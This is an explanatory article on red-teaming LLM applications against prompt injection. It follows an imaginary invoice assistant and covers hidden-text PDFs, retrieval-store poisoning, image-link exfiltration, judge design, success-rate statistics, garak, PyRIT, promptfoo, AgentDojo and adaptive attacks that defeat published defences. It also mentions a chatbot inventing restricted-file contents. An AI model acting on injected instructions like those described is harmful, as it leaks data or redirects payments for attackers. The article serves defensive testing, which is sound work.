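# Testing large language model applications against prompt injection and malicious input

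## How an LLM application works and where hostile input enters

An LLM application is a program that sends text to a large language model (LLM) and uses its output. The model only produces a likely continuation of the text it receives. Ordinary code around it opens files, searches databases, shows web pages and sends mail. Customer-service chatbots, e-mail assistants and programming tools all work this way. In some applications, called agents, the model also chooses what happens next by writing tool calls, which are requests that the surrounding program run a named function with given arguments.

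Much of the text that LLM applications process comes from strangers, some of them hostile. A sentence hidden in a document can change what the model does, a weakness that security researchers call prompt injection. A malformed file or an odd string can also break the code that runs before or after the model, as it could in any other software. Testers try to find both kinds of fault first by attacking the application with its owner's permission, a practice they call red-teaming.

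### One invoice, from inbox to reply

An imaginary invoice assistant handles the PDF invoices that suppliers e-mail to a company. It reads each invoice, looks up the supplier in the company's database and drafts a reply, which a clerk sees as a web page before it goes out. The developer uses a system prompt, the standing instructions that come before all other text, to tell the model to extract the supplier's name, the amount and the due date, compare them with the records and write a polite answer.

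The application first receives the PDF, and the sender controls every byte of it. A file parser, usually a downloaded library whose code the developer has never read, turns the bytes into text. A malformed file can crash the parser or, in the worst case, make it run the sender's code before the model receives any text. A PDF can also contain white text on a white background. The parser extracts this text along with the rest, so the model receives words that the clerk doesn't see on the invoice.

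Next, a cleaning step joins broken lines, removes odd characters and shortens long documents. The sender still chose the text, even though the developer wrote the cleaning rules. If the application has a filter for suspicious phrases, it may well run at this step. Natanzi and Tang note in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) that attackers get past such filters by changing the script, the Unicode characters or the word boundaries while keeping the meaning.

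The code then fills the gaps in a prompt template with the supplier's record, the invoice and perhaps some earlier letters from a retrieval store, the collection of documents from which an application fetches passages to add to the model's input. This joins the developer's words and the stranger's words, which were in separate variables until now, into one string. The retrieval store also lets an attack take effect later, since a hostile invoice that the assistant filed in March can return to the model's input in June, alongside another supplier's bill.

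The tokenizer cuts the string into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each with a number. Some tokens are markers that show where the developer's text stops and the user's text or a document begins. A sender who can write something that the tokenizer converts into a marker can forge that boundary. The developer probably wrote neither the tokenizer nor the template library, so another possible attacker is someone who tampers with third-party code. Unlike a dishonest supplier, who attacks through the invoice, someone who slips bad code into the PDF library attacks every company that installs it.

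The model then produces its answer. The model's maker trained it, the developer wrote the system prompt, and the supplier wrote much of the remaining input, so all three influence the answer but none fully controls it. The model may misread the invoice total, or it may follow an instruction that the supplier put in the invoice.

An output parser extracts useful fields from the model's answer, such as a name, a sum, a tool call or the body of a letter. Later code tends to treat these fields as the application's own data, although a stranger's input helped shape them. The harm depends on where the fields go. If the program pastes the supplier's name into a database command, a crafted name can change the command. If the web page renders the model's text as HTML, the clerk's browser may run a script or load an image from a server the attacker chose. An e-mail can go to the wrong person or include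 another supplier's prices.

### Prompt injection, direct and indirect, and jailbreaks

Prompt injection is text from an untrusted source that makes the model act against the wishes of the developer or user. In direct injection, the user types the text, as when a clerk tries to get the assistant to ignore a payment limit in its system prompt. In indirect injection, the text arrives in a document, a web page or the result of a tool call, and the user may never see it. A jailbreak is a user's attempt to make a model produce output its maker has forbidden, such as instructions for making a weapon.

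Prompt injection became public in 2022. The AI security company Preamble reported it to OpenAI, the maker of GPT-3, on 3 May and kept it private until 22 September, according to Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022). Riley Goodside posted examples on 11 September. The next day, the software developer Simon Willison discussed them in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (2022) and proposed the name "prompt injection", by analogy with SQL injection, an older attack on databases.

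In those examples, the attacker was the person typing. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) studied attacks in which the user is the victim. They planted instructions in material that an application would fetch for itself, and tested this on Microsoft's Bing Chat, code-completion tools and applications they built for the purpose. Instructions on a web page took effect even when they were invisible to a person viewing it. The routes they survey include pages returned by a search, text that a user copies from the attacker's site, images, and e-mails that an assistant processes automatically, as the invoice assistant does. Their qualitative demonstrations show that the attack works but not how often.

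They describe harms well beyond theft. An attacker can make the model misreport a document without any tool call, so that the clerk reads that the invoice matches the records when it does not.

Willison (2025), in *Prompt injection*, a collection of posts, calls an attack prompt injection only if a program has combined trusted text with untrusted text. People often use "jailbreak" as a synonym, but by this definition a jailbreak attacks the model, while prompt injection attacks an application. The two overlap because many chat products keep some of their safety rules in the system prompt, and a user who overrides those rules has done both. Natanzi and Tang accordingly treat jailbreaking as a possible goal of prompt injection.

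The distinction between jailbreaks and prompt injection matters most to someone choosing tests or filters. A jailbreak is usually a request for something objectionable, which a filter can be trained to recognize. An injected line in an invoice may be a request only for last quarter's sales figures, which would be reasonable coming from the finance director. Willison warns that a detector trained on jailbreaks may miss such a line.

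### Why the model has no parameterised query

Programs send commands to many databases in a language called SQL. Suppose the invoice assistant looks up a supplier by pasting the name from the invoice into an SQL command. A name that contains the right punctuation can end the name early and start a new command, which the database will run. Programmers call this SQL injection, and they can reliably prevent it with a parameterised query, in which the program sends the command with a placeholder and supplies the name separately. The database then treats whatever the name contains as a value, never as a command. Processors enforce a similar separation between code and data in memory. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) explains that an operating system can keep code where nothing may overwrite it and data where nothing may execute it.

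In 2022 Willison hoped for a version of GPT-3 that likewise took instructions and data as separate inputs. One of OpenAI's models already did, but injection through the data input still worked. By April 2023 Willison had added a note that such "parameterized prompts" were extremely difficult, if not impossible, to implement on current designs.

In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, its technical director for platforms research. The article argues that the comparison misleads security staff by suggesting that a similar fix must exist. A database engine processes commands and values separately, whereas a language model predicts the next token from one sequence of tokens. Training a model to favour the developer's text, or marking the invoice as data, adds a distinction between instructions and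 data to a mechanism that has none.

Chat models receive labels that mark text as system, user or tool text. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, measured how models represent these labels internally. They wrapped identical passages of web text in each of five role labels and trained a simple classifier to recognise the label from the model's internal activity. Because the words were the same each time, the classifier could learn only the effect of the label. They then labelled user-style text as tool output. In three of the models, the classifier still put the probability of "user" at between 79 and 88 percent.

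So the models had relied largely on how the text sounded. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the attack success rate per attempt also rose with the measured confusion, from 2 percent in the group with the least to 70 percent in the group with the most.

*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) proves that a model cannot perfectly prevent prompt injection if it maps instructions and data into the same vector space (the lists of numbers with which it represents tokens) and no external mechanism separates them. The theorem does not apply to architectures that enforce separation, and even where it applies, attacks can be very hard to find.

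Recent models make prompt injection hard. Willison (2026), in *162 posts tagged “prompt-injection”*, reports an evaluation that the AI company Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs in July 2026. It covered 72 scenarios of indirect injection against Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and none of 720 attempts succeeded against three recent models. The agent also ran with an automatic check that can block dangerous actions, so the result reflects both the models and the check. In a separate public challenge, about 6,000 attempts to extract a secret from an assistant by e-mail all failed.

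Attacks could still succeed occasionally even though none of the 720 attempts did. If attacks succeed with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of seeing no success in 720 is (1 − *p*)^720, which is about 5 percent for *p* = 1/240. The result is therefore only just inconsistent with a true success rate of one in 240, and the evidence is weaker still because ten tries at one scenario are not really independent. An attacker who can send invoices for free may accept a one-in-240 chance of success. Willison accepts that the newer models are much harder to inject, but still advises against deploying one where a successful injection could do irreversible damage.

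David C reaches the same practical position from an older idea, the confused deputy. A confused deputy is a program tricked into using its privileges for someone who lacks them. Programmers can usually fix such a program, but David C considers a language model "inherently confusable". The developer should therefore assume that an attacker can sometimes reach any tool the model can reach, and should limit those tools with ordinary code. David C also repeats a rule of thumb that the model's privileges should drop to those of the party whose text it is processing. The invoice assistant, for example, would see only one supplier's records while handling that supplier's bill.

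### Private data, untrusted content and a way out

How much data an attacker can steal through an injection depends on what else the application can do. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, names three conditions that together let an attacker steal data: the application can access private data, it takes in content that an attacker might control, and it can communicate externally.

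The invoice assistant meets all of them. The supplier database holds bank details and negotiated prices, and anyone with the company's address can send an invoice. Data can leave in the reply, which a clerk checks before it is sent. But the clerk reads the draft on a web page, and if that page loads a picture from an address that the model wrote, the request for the picture can carry data to the attacker's server as soon as the draft appears, before the clerk has decided anything. Willison lists image loading and clickable links among the ways to leak data that developers overlook.

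Removing any one condition breaks the chain. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) applies this to a similar e-mail assistant, and the same options are available here. The company could accept invoices only from trusted senders, but an attacker could still take over a trusted supplier's mailbox. It could cut the assistant off from the database, but then the assistant could no longer check anything. Or it could limit where data can go, by sending replies only to the address on file and preventing the page from loading anything from outside. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT takes the third approach. According to OpenAI's description, which Willison quotes, it restricts outgoing network requests but does not keep injections out of the content that ChatGPT processes, so a hostile file can still distort an answer.

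An attack can also do harm without leaking private data. If the assistant can update supplier records, a hostile invoice might cause it to change the account into which the company pays. Meta therefore widens the last condition to cover any change of state, and allows an unsupervised agent at most two of the three properties in a session. Willison welcomed the change but objected that Meta's diagram had marked the combination of untrusted input and the power to change things as "safe". Meta changed the label to "lower risk", and one of its security researchers explained that access to any sensitive system counts as the private-data property, so an agent without that property could alter only things that do not matter. On that reading, the supplier records are a sensitive system, so the assistant has all three properties and needs supervision.

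Human supervision is weaker than it sounds. In a controlled study by Anthropic, which Willison also describes, 1,053 paid developers worked with a programming agent, and the experimenters replaced one ordinary permission request with a plainly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent of the developers refused it. A clerk reviewing a hundred draft letters to suppliers has a different task, but is similarly tempted to approve them without checking.

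### Testing the model is not testing the application

A tester of the invoice assistant has three things to examine: how the model responds to hostile input; the pre-processing code, which handles input before the model receives it; and the output-handling code, which parses, displays, stores or executes what the model writes. The model gets most of the attention, but serious faults can remain in the surrounding code even when the model tests well.

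In *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities*, Ma, Rong and colleagues (2026) gathered 2,888 published vulnerabilities in 230 open-source components for LLM software and traced by hand how an attacker would exploit them. They kept 116 as relevant to LLM systems. In 75 of these, the attacker gets in through a file path, a network setting or an ordinary parser, and the model plays no part, so testers who only send prompts to the model will not find them.

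The other 41 do need the model, but the damage still happens in the code that receives its output. In 20 cases the surrounding program executed model-generated code or expressions, and in 7 it ran a generated database query. Another 7 depended on which tool the model chose or what arguments it supplied. In the last 7, the program displayed or parsed the output unsafely. A test that scores only the model's text would miss what the program did with it. These counts come from published reports on open-source components, so the proportions may differ in companies' private software.

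An application can fail even when the model behaves correctly. Suppose the supplier's name on an invoice contains punctuation that has a special meaning in SQL. The model copies the name exactly, as the developer asked, and the program pastes it into an SQL command. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* makes the general point that hostile data can corrupt the arguments of a tool call even when the agent follows only its owner's instructions. Preventing this attack requires a change to the program, such as using a parameterised query, because the model is already doing what it should.

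A model test can also overstate the risk. An injection that succeeds against a bare model may do no harm in a translation program with no tools or private data, but the same injection is dangerous in an agent that can write to a database. The outcome depends on the model and the application together, and published flaws often combine several factors. In 37 percent of the GitHub security advisories that *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (2026) analyses, prompt manipulation, weak output handling and the authority to act occur together.

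## Tests that use a fixed set of attack prompts

The simplest way to test an LLM application against hostile input is to prepare a list of attacks, send each one and count how many succeed. Because the list stays the same, a developer can use it to compare two models, or the same assistant before and after a change. The hard parts are deciding what counts as a success and judging how secure the application is when no attack succeeds.

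### Specifying a test

Before sending any attack prompts, the tester must decide what the attacker controls, what the application must protect, which outcome counts as a failure and how the judge will detect it. The judge determines whether an attack succeeded, and may be a program, a model or a person.

Alpay and Alpay (2026) make these choices explicit in *AgentSecBench*. Their attacker can write or influence retrieved documents and tool results, but cannot edit the system prompt, the defence or the scoring code. The user's request is harmless. The attacker succeeds if the model reveals a planted secret, prints an override marker or selects a forbidden action. Each outcome corresponds to an exact string, so a program can check whether the attack succeeded by searching the reply.

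They also pair every hostile document with a harmless one and subtract the harmless document's result from the hostile one's. If the forbidden action appears in 12 of 100 replies to hostile documents and in 9 of 100 replies to harmless ones, the attack accounts for only 3 percentage points, and the model's ordinary mistakes account for the other 9.

A test of whether the invoice assistant leaks one supplier's prices to another could use a canary, a unique made-up string planted in the protected data.

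| Part of the test | Choice for the invoice assistant |
|---|---|
| Attacker controls | Everything in one PDF invoice, including text that a person cannot see on the page |
| Attacker cannot change | The system prompt, the supplier database, the application's code, the judge |
| Ordinary task | Extract the supplier's name, the amount and the due date, and draft a reply |
| Protected data | The price agreement of a second, invented supplier, which contains the canary |
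| Forbidden outcome | The canary appears in the draft or in any outgoing request |
| Judge | A program searches the draft and the log of outgoing requests for the canary |
| Control | The same invoice without the hostile text |
| Runs | 60 different hostile invoices, five runs each, every run on a fresh copy of the database |

The judge reads the request log because data can also leave through a picture address, which the visible letter doesn't show.

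If the attacks fail in this test, the cleaning step may have removed the hidden text before it reached the model. That protects the company until someone replaces the PDF library, but it doesn't show whether the model can resist the attack. Alpay and Alpay therefore check whether the forbidden string is still in the input before the model runs. If the string is still there and attacks rarely succeed, the tested model has resisted them. When a defence has removed the string, the model can print it only by inventing it.

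An attack may also fail because the assistant could not have done what the attacker wanted under any circumstances. According to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), AgentDojo, a widely used test environment for agents, can check for this by running the attacker's task on its own, as though the user had asked for it. If the invoice assistant cannot find the second supplier's price agreement even when the clerk requests it, its failure to leak the agreement is little evidence that it resists injection.

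Checking for the canary can also miss leaks. A model that paraphrases the second supplier's discount has leaked it without printing the string. Alpay and Alpay note that although finding the canary proves a leak, its absence does not prove that nothing leaked.

### Programs and models as judges

A programmatic judge looks for definite evidence, such as a string in the reply, a changed database record or a tool call in the log. It costs almost nothing to run and gives the same answer every time, but it makes mistakes when the pattern it matches is only loosely connected to the event being tested for. Song (2026) recalls in *Scoring Scorers* that PyRIT, Microsoft's red-teaming toolkit, at first checked replies for a password, or for the word "Sorry" as a sign of refusal. A leaked password is itself the harm, but an apology is weaker evidence of refusal, since a model can apologise and then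 comply, or refuse without apologising.

Keyword judges can also count a warning as a successful attack. If the assistant tells the clerk that an invoice contains a suspicious instruction and quotes it, a program that searches for words from the instruction will find them in the quotation.

A model judge applies written criteria to the reply, so it can recognise a paraphrase. However, Song reports that PyRIT's model judges sometimes flagged replies that were off topic, or that sounded dangerous but were harmless, and could miss harmful content behind disclaimers and polite wording.

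In prompt injection tests, the judge may have to read the text that carries the attack. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *AgentDojo* that an injection that can hijack the agent might also hijack the judge. They use ordinary code to inspect what the agent did.

A judge that reads only the reply may also be unable to tell whether the application did what the reply describes. *An introduction to automated LLM red teaming*, from the security firm NVISO, describes a test of a deliberately weak chatbot with a model as judge. The judge marked one case as a breach because the reply appeared to give the contents of a restricted file, but a model can make up such contents without opening any file. The log of tool calls would show whether the file was opened. If it was, the program needs a permission check; otherwise, the problem is that the model misled its user.

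Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026), in *When Scanners Lie*, measured how much the choice of judge affects results. They ran 25 attack categories from the scanner garak against three models, producing about 23,000 prompt-reply pairs. Garak's own judges, most of them rule-based, labelled each reply, and so did a general model judge. Garak's labels differed from the model judge's on more than 5 percent of replies in 22 of the 25 categories, and on more than half in six. In one category, which tries to make models produce false claims, they differed on 97 percent.

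Another model, used as the reference, relabelled the replies in those 22 categories without seeing the earlier labels. The model judge agreed with it on 89 percent of replies, and garak's judges on 72 percent. These figures measure agreement with a model that may make some of the same mistakes as the model judge. One of the researchers also labelled 200 replies by hand and agreed with the reference model on 93 percent. In most of the disagreements, the reference model counted the attack as a success and the researcher did not, often because the attack had only partly worked.

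Rules still did better in 4 of the 22 categories. In one of these, which tests whether models repeat passages from their training data, rules scored 88 percent and the model judge scored 79. The best overall result, 89.9 percent, came from replacing 17 of garak's judges and keeping the rest. So for the invoice assistant, a program should look for the canary and inspect the tool calls, and a model can check the draft for paraphrased prices.

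Small judging errors distort the measured success rate most when attacks rarely work. Suppose 5 of 1,000 attempts succeed, and the judge flags all five but also wrongly flags 2 percent of the failures. It will flag about 25 replies, 20 of them wrongly, and the measured success rate will be 2.5 percent instead of 0.5 percent. A reviewer can correct the rate by reading the 25 flagged replies. Missed successes are harder to find because they are among the hundreds of replies the judge didn't flag, so a reviewer should also read a random sample of those.

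### Attack success rate and repeated attempts

The attack success rate is the number of successful attacks divided by the number tried. Erez and colleagues write it as an average over *N* attempts, where the judge scores each attempt 1 for success or 0 for failure. The rate therefore depends on both the model and the judge.

The success rate also depends on what the tester counts. Suppose an attacker tries ten times at each of 100 scenarios, succeeding once in 20 of them and never in the other 80. The rate is 2 percent per attempt (20 of 1,000) and 20 percent per scenario (20 of 100). The per-attempt rate describes a single invoice, and the per-scenario rate describes a sender who can try ten times.

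Some judges give a score instead of a yes or no, so someone has to set a threshold for a successful attack. According to garak's *Scan evaluation*, the scanner's default threshold is a score of 0.5 or higher. The default in Strands Agents, an agent toolkit, is 0.3, according to *Scoring attacks* in its manual. The two scales may not be equivalent, but on either one, changing the threshold can change the measured success rate even when the application stays the same. The Strands toolkit also leaves out attempts that end in an error, such as a crash of the target. That is reasonable for measuring prompt injection, but a tester should look at the crashes separately, since an invoice that crashes the assistant may have exposed a fault in the PDF parser.

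A low rate per attempt can still be dangerous. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

At *p* = 0.5 percent, 100 attempts give a 39 percent chance of at least one success, and 500 attempts give 92 percent.

When no attack in a test succeeds, as in the 720 attempts against Claude Code, the result sets only an upper limit on the true success rate. After 300 independent attempts with no successes, a tester can say with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below about 1 percent, since 0.99^300 is about 5 percent. At a rate of 1 percent, an attacker who sent 100 malicious invoices would have a 63 percent chance of at least one succeeding. The upper limit after *n* attempts with no successes is about 3/*n*, so lowering it to 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 attempts.

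All of this assumes that the runs are independent, which is often untrue of fixed sets. The invoice test above has 300 runs but only 60 different invoices. If the five runs of each invoice always end the same way, the 300 runs give no more information than 60 would, and the upper limit rises from 1 percent to about 5 percent. Repeats add especially little at temperature zero, where the model picks its most likely next token and so gives nearly the same reply each time. Testers use this setting to make results reproducible. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026), for example, ran 13 models on AgentDojo at temperature zero.

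The formula also fails when success rates differ between scenarios. Suppose attacks succeed in 0.5 percent of attempts on average. If every scenario has that rate, 100 attempts at each will succeed at least once in about 39 percent of scenarios. If attacks always succeed in one scenario out of 200 and never in the others, 100 attempts at each will succeed in only 0.5 percent of scenarios. The average is the same in both cases, so a tester should report results for each scenario. Attempts also stop being independent when an attacker uses each refusal to revise the next attempt, and the formula may then greatly understate the risk.

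Testers need to report every attack success rate alongside a measure of how well the assistant does ordinary work, because an assistant can prevent leaks simply by refusing to process any invoices. Debenedetti and colleagues report three numbers: the share of ordinary tasks the agent completes when there is no attack, the share of attacked scenarios in which it still completes the user's task without harmful side effects, and the share in which the attacker succeeds. One defence they tested, a classifier that stopped the agent whenever it detected an injection, raised so many false alarms that the agent became much less useful.

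Weak models can look safe for a similar reason. In the same tests, models that were better at ordinary tasks tended to be easier to attack. Debenedetti and colleagues suggest that weaker models often tried to follow the injected instruction but failed. Switching to a more capable model could therefore make an application less secure, even if the new model is no more likely to try to follow injected instructions.

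### How garak, PyRIT and promptfoo work

Testers can write all of this themselves, but most of the software already exists. Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues (2024) modelled their scanner, *garak*, on Nmap, a program that maps a computer network by sending packets and analysing the answers. A "generator" connects to the target, and a "probe" sends prompts designed to cause one kind of failure. Optional "buffs" alter the prompts before they are sent, for example by paraphrasing them. "Detectors" then score the replies. Many detectors look for a fixed phrase that a successful attack would make the model print. Others use trained classifiers, and one checks a public register to see whether the software packages a model recommends exist.

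NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner* describes version 0.18.0 of the tool, lists more than 190 probes, and says garak can test anything from a bare model to a complete application. Garak's rates are per attempt, and by default it collects five replies to each prompt, so a result of 840 out of 840 represents 168 prompts.

The manual page *Detector Quality Metrics* gives the precision (the share of flagged replies that were real failures) and recall (the share of real failures that were flagged) for detectors that the garak project has checked against labelled replies. Another page, *Calibration*, explains how garak compares a target with a reference group of recent models, and warns that a model can score well relative to that group but poorly in absolute terms. For example, if the reference models resist 40 percent of attempts on average, with a standard deviation of 10 points, a model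 that resists 55 percent ranks as "much better than average" but still fails on 45 percent of attempts.

Garak's prompts are mostly text, but the invoice assistant accepts PDFs by e-mail. Sending the text straight to the model would skip the parser, the cleaning step and the template. Garak accepts any Python function as a generator, so the tester can write a short one that puts each prompt into a PDF, mails it and returns the draft reply. The scan then covers the route a dishonest supplier would use, although it won't find malformed files that crash the parser.

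PyRIT is more of a toolkit for building tests. According to Microsoft's *PyRIT*, testers can combine targets, attack strategies and scoring methods, run standard scenarios at large scale, and keep every conversation in a database. The targets include web applications, which PyRIT operates through a browser. Microsoft now distributes it as a single package containing a command-line scanner, a graphical interface and a Python framework. Version 1.0.0 came out on 24 July 2026 and 1.1.0 on 4 September, according to Rubinlake's *PyRIT Assess*.

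Many PyRIT attacks run over several turns, and Song explains that a verdict of "true" from the judge ends such an attack at once. A false alarm therefore records a success that did not happen and cuts off a conversation that might have led to a real one.

Promptfoo generates attacks tailored to the application being tested. According to Promptfoo, the tester supplies a target and a statement of the application's purpose. Modules called plugins generate hostile inputs for particular weaknesses, and strategies determine how the tool delivers them. A model then grades the replies. Promptfoo's *Best Practices for Configuring AI Red Teaming* calls the description of the application the most important part of the setup and recommends that it cover the users, their access to data and tools, and any forbidden behaviour. These details make up most of a test specification. Without them, the scan misses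 weaknesses and the grader has little basis for its verdicts.

The NVISO test, which used promptfoo, shows how misleading results from a small set can be. The tool reported that the chatbot passed 93.33 percent of the cases, but the consultant's manual review found one breach that the grader had missed, which lowered the figure to 86.66 percent. These percentages fit a set of 15 cases, where one wrong verdict changes the result by almost 7 points. With a strategy that refines its attacks over several rounds, the pass rate fell to 73.3 percent after review. On 15 cases, that means four breaches instead of two, a difference that chance could easily produce.

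The more important finding from that chatbot is that its program told the model which functions each user was allowed to call but never checked permissions itself. One successful breach is enough to show that the program should check them, and a higher pass rate would not be a substitute for that check.

### AgentDojo and the saturation of fixed benchmarks

Scanners like these mostly check what a model writes, but agents also act. Debenedetti and colleagues built AgentDojo to test those actions. It simulates an office workspace with e-mail and calendar, a Slack messaging group, a travel agency and a bank, each with invented data and tools that read or change it. The agent is given a user task, such as paying a bill, while the attacker's text tries to make it carry out an injection task, such as sending the attacker money. The software plants this text somewhere the agent will read during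 its work and a stranger could plausibly control, such as the body of an e-mail. When the agent has finished, one function checks whether it completed the user task and another checks whether the attacker's goal was achieved.

The benchmark pairs each user task with every injection task in the same setting. The workspace setting has 40 user tasks and 6 injection tasks, which makes 240 scenarios. Slack adds 105, travel 140 and banking 144, for a total of 629 in the first version. By June 2026 there were over 900, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*.

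The original results are dated, but they show what affects the attack success rate. The best general-purpose attack message succeeded against GPT-4o, then one of the strongest models, in 47.7 percent of scenarios when it used the correct names for both the user and the model. The rate was 45.8 percent with neutral forms of address and 23.2 percent with the wrong name for the user. Picking the best of four messages for each scenario raised success by another 10 percent. Attacks succeeded 92 percent of the time in the Slack setting, where the attacker controlled much of what the agent read. One attack goal in the travel setting failed every time because it required two unrelated actions and the agent often completed only one.

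The choice of scenarios also affected the results for defences. The most effective defence made the agent select its tools before reading any untrusted text, and cut the attack success rate per scenario to 7.5 percent. It worked partly because many user tasks only required reading data, while the attacker needed to write or send something. The defence could not help in the 17 percent of scenarios where the tools for the user's task were also enough for the attack. This overlap would be more common in an application that mainly sends replies, like the invoice assistant, than it was in AgentDojo.

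Two other benchmarks from this period are InjecAgent and WASP. InjecAgent gives the model a single hostile tool result and evaluates its response, without requiring it to plan or choose which tools to call. WASP tests agents that navigate websites.

*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that since the fall of 2025, the fixed attacks in AgentDojo, InjecAgent and WASP no longer succeed against frontier models. A developer who runs the original AgentDojo attacks on a current frontier model should therefore expect a success rate near zero, and will learn little about how that model compares with others.

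It is less clear what the models have learned. Most of AgentDojo's attackers want something obviously malicious, and a model may refuse because it recognises the harm, even if it would follow a harmless instruction from the same source. The 2024 results also suggested this, since attacks rarely succeeded when the goal was unusually sensitive, such as e-mailing an authentication code. To separate recognising harm from ignoring injected instructions, Kurakin and colleagues built 100 scenarios in which the attacker wants an unrelated and often innocuous tool call. In one, a user books a tutoring session and the injected text instructs the agent to log health measurements. A program counts an attack as successful only if the agent calls the function the attacker wanted with almost exactly the right arguments.

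This design suits the invoice assistant well because a dishonest supplier does not need to ask for anything that looks criminal. A request to copy another address into the reply, or to describe a disputed amount as agreed, could pass for ordinary correspondence, so a test set made only of obviously harmful requests would miss this kind of attack.

### Rerunning the set after a change

A saturated set can still catch faults that return. Strands Agents recommends rerunning the same attacks after any change to the prompt or the tools. Changes to the model or retrieval store also call for a rerun, but the developer may not notice all of them. Derczynski and colleagues point out that providers update models that are in use, sometimes from one day to the next.

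Each kind of change can invalidate an earlier pass. A new model may follow injected instructions that the old one ignored, and an edit to the system prompt may remove a sentence that had helped block an attack. New letters in the retrieval store change what reaches the model alongside an invoice. A new tool can create outcomes that the old judge never checked for. If the invoice assistant can now update bank details, the canary test will still pass even if an attacker redirects payments, so the tester has to add a forbidden outcome and a database check for it.

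Strands Agents' *Red teaming* advises developers to keep every attack that has succeeded in a regression suite. Each attack needs to be run repeatedly after a repair. One that works one time in five has a 33 percent chance (0.8^5) of failing five times in a row, so five clean runs are weak evidence that the repair worked. It takes 14 clean runs to bring that chance below 5 percent.

Results are comparable only if the attacks and the judge also stay the same. Promptfoo's usual command both generates the test cases and runs them, so the cases match the current configuration but may differ after it changes. A developer can keep the attacks the same by saving the generated cases and repeating only the evaluation. PyRIT computes an identifier from the settings that could affect scoring, including the judge's model, instructions and temperature, and stores the judge's measured accuracy under that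 identifier. A team that switches judges can have the new one score the stored replies from earlier runs, which costs far less than attacking the old version again.

A pass on the regression suite means that the known attacks, as worded, did not succeed in this run. The 95 percent limits above apply only to attacks like those in the set, which is not a random sample of future attacks. The set also becomes less useful as it is reused. Derczynski and colleagues warn that defenders work to score well against known weaknesses with little concern for whether the improvement carries over to new ones. Kurakin and colleagues found that models with excellent results on public benchmarks still followed injected instructions when the attacker could keep revising the text.

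## Tests in which the attacker adapts to the defence

An adaptive attacker is a person or program that revises an attack after seeing how the defence responds. For example, a dishonest supplier whose first hostile invoice fails can change the wording and send another. Adaptive attackers often succeed against models and defences that stop every prompt in a fixed set. An attack success rate therefore means little unless the tester also reports who attacked, how many tries they had and what they could see.

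In *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (January 2025), the US AI Safety Institute, a government testing body, ran attacks on an agent based on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in AgentDojo, the simulated workplace described above. The strongest existing attack succeeded in 11 percent of scenarios. Red-teamers then wrote new attacks for that model, and the best of these succeeded in 81 percent.

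### How an adaptive attack works

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) describe most adaptive attacks as one loop. The attacker writes a batch of texts, sends them to the target, scores the results, and uses the most promising texts to write the next batch.

They ran this loop in four ways. Gradient-based methods use a model's internal weights to calculate which changes to the text would make the desired output more likely, so the attacker needs access to those weights. In reinforcement learning, a language model writes the attacks and is trained to write successful ones more often. Search methods also use a language model, but have it rewrite the best attempts so far without training it. The fourth way is to recruit people to write the attacks.

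The search attacker used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to write new versions of the hostile text. A second model read the target's responses and scored each version from 1 to 10. Most early attempts fail, and a score, unlike a pass-or-fail result, shows which of them came closest. The search stopped after 800 queries to the target. For the human attacks, more than 500 people competed online for $20,000 in prizes, and they could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls as it processed their text.

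### Twelve published defences

Nasr and colleagues used these methods against 12 published defences. Most of the defences had let through almost no attacks in their own developers' tests, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the 12.

Two of the defences only change the prompt. Spotlighting uses special markers to separate trusted from untrusted text, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. A developer could add either one to the invoice assistant in an afternoon. The table gives the percentage of AgentDojo scenarios in which a fixed attack succeeded, then the percentage in which the search succeeded within 800 queries.

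| Model | No defence | Spotlighting | Prompt Sandwiching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30 → 100 | 28 → 99 | 21 → 95 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 35 → 100 | 28 → 99 | 25 → 100 |
| MetaSecAlign 70B | 5 → 96 | 1 → 99 | 4 → 99 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0 → 75 | 0 → 47 | 0 → 69 |

Nasr and colleagues summarise these results as attack success rates "as low as 1%" under fixed attacks and above 95 percent under adaptive ones. The 1 percent figure comes from one model, MetaSecAlign 70B, a version of Llama that its developers had already trained to resist injected instructions. Even without Spotlighting, the fixed attack worked on that model in only 5 percent of scenarios. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, Spotlighting lowered the rate from 30 to 28 percent, so most of the apparent protection came from the choice of model.

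GPT-5 Mini doesn't fit the summary. The fixed attack never worked on it, with or without a defence, so it could not show whether either defence helped. The search succeeded in 75 percent of scenarios without a defence and in 47 percent with Spotlighting. Spotlighting may have made this model harder to attack, but the search ran only once per scenario and its results vary a lot between runs.

The fixed attack in the table also sent only one message per scenario, while the search could send hundreds, so the table doesn't show how much the search gained from having more tries and how much from learning from them.

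In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of adapting from the effect of making more attempts. They gave one attacking model a fixed number of queries, which it used either as independent attempts or as a sequence in which it saw each result before writing the next text. For the same number of queries, the sequence succeeded more often, and its advantage grew with the number of queries.

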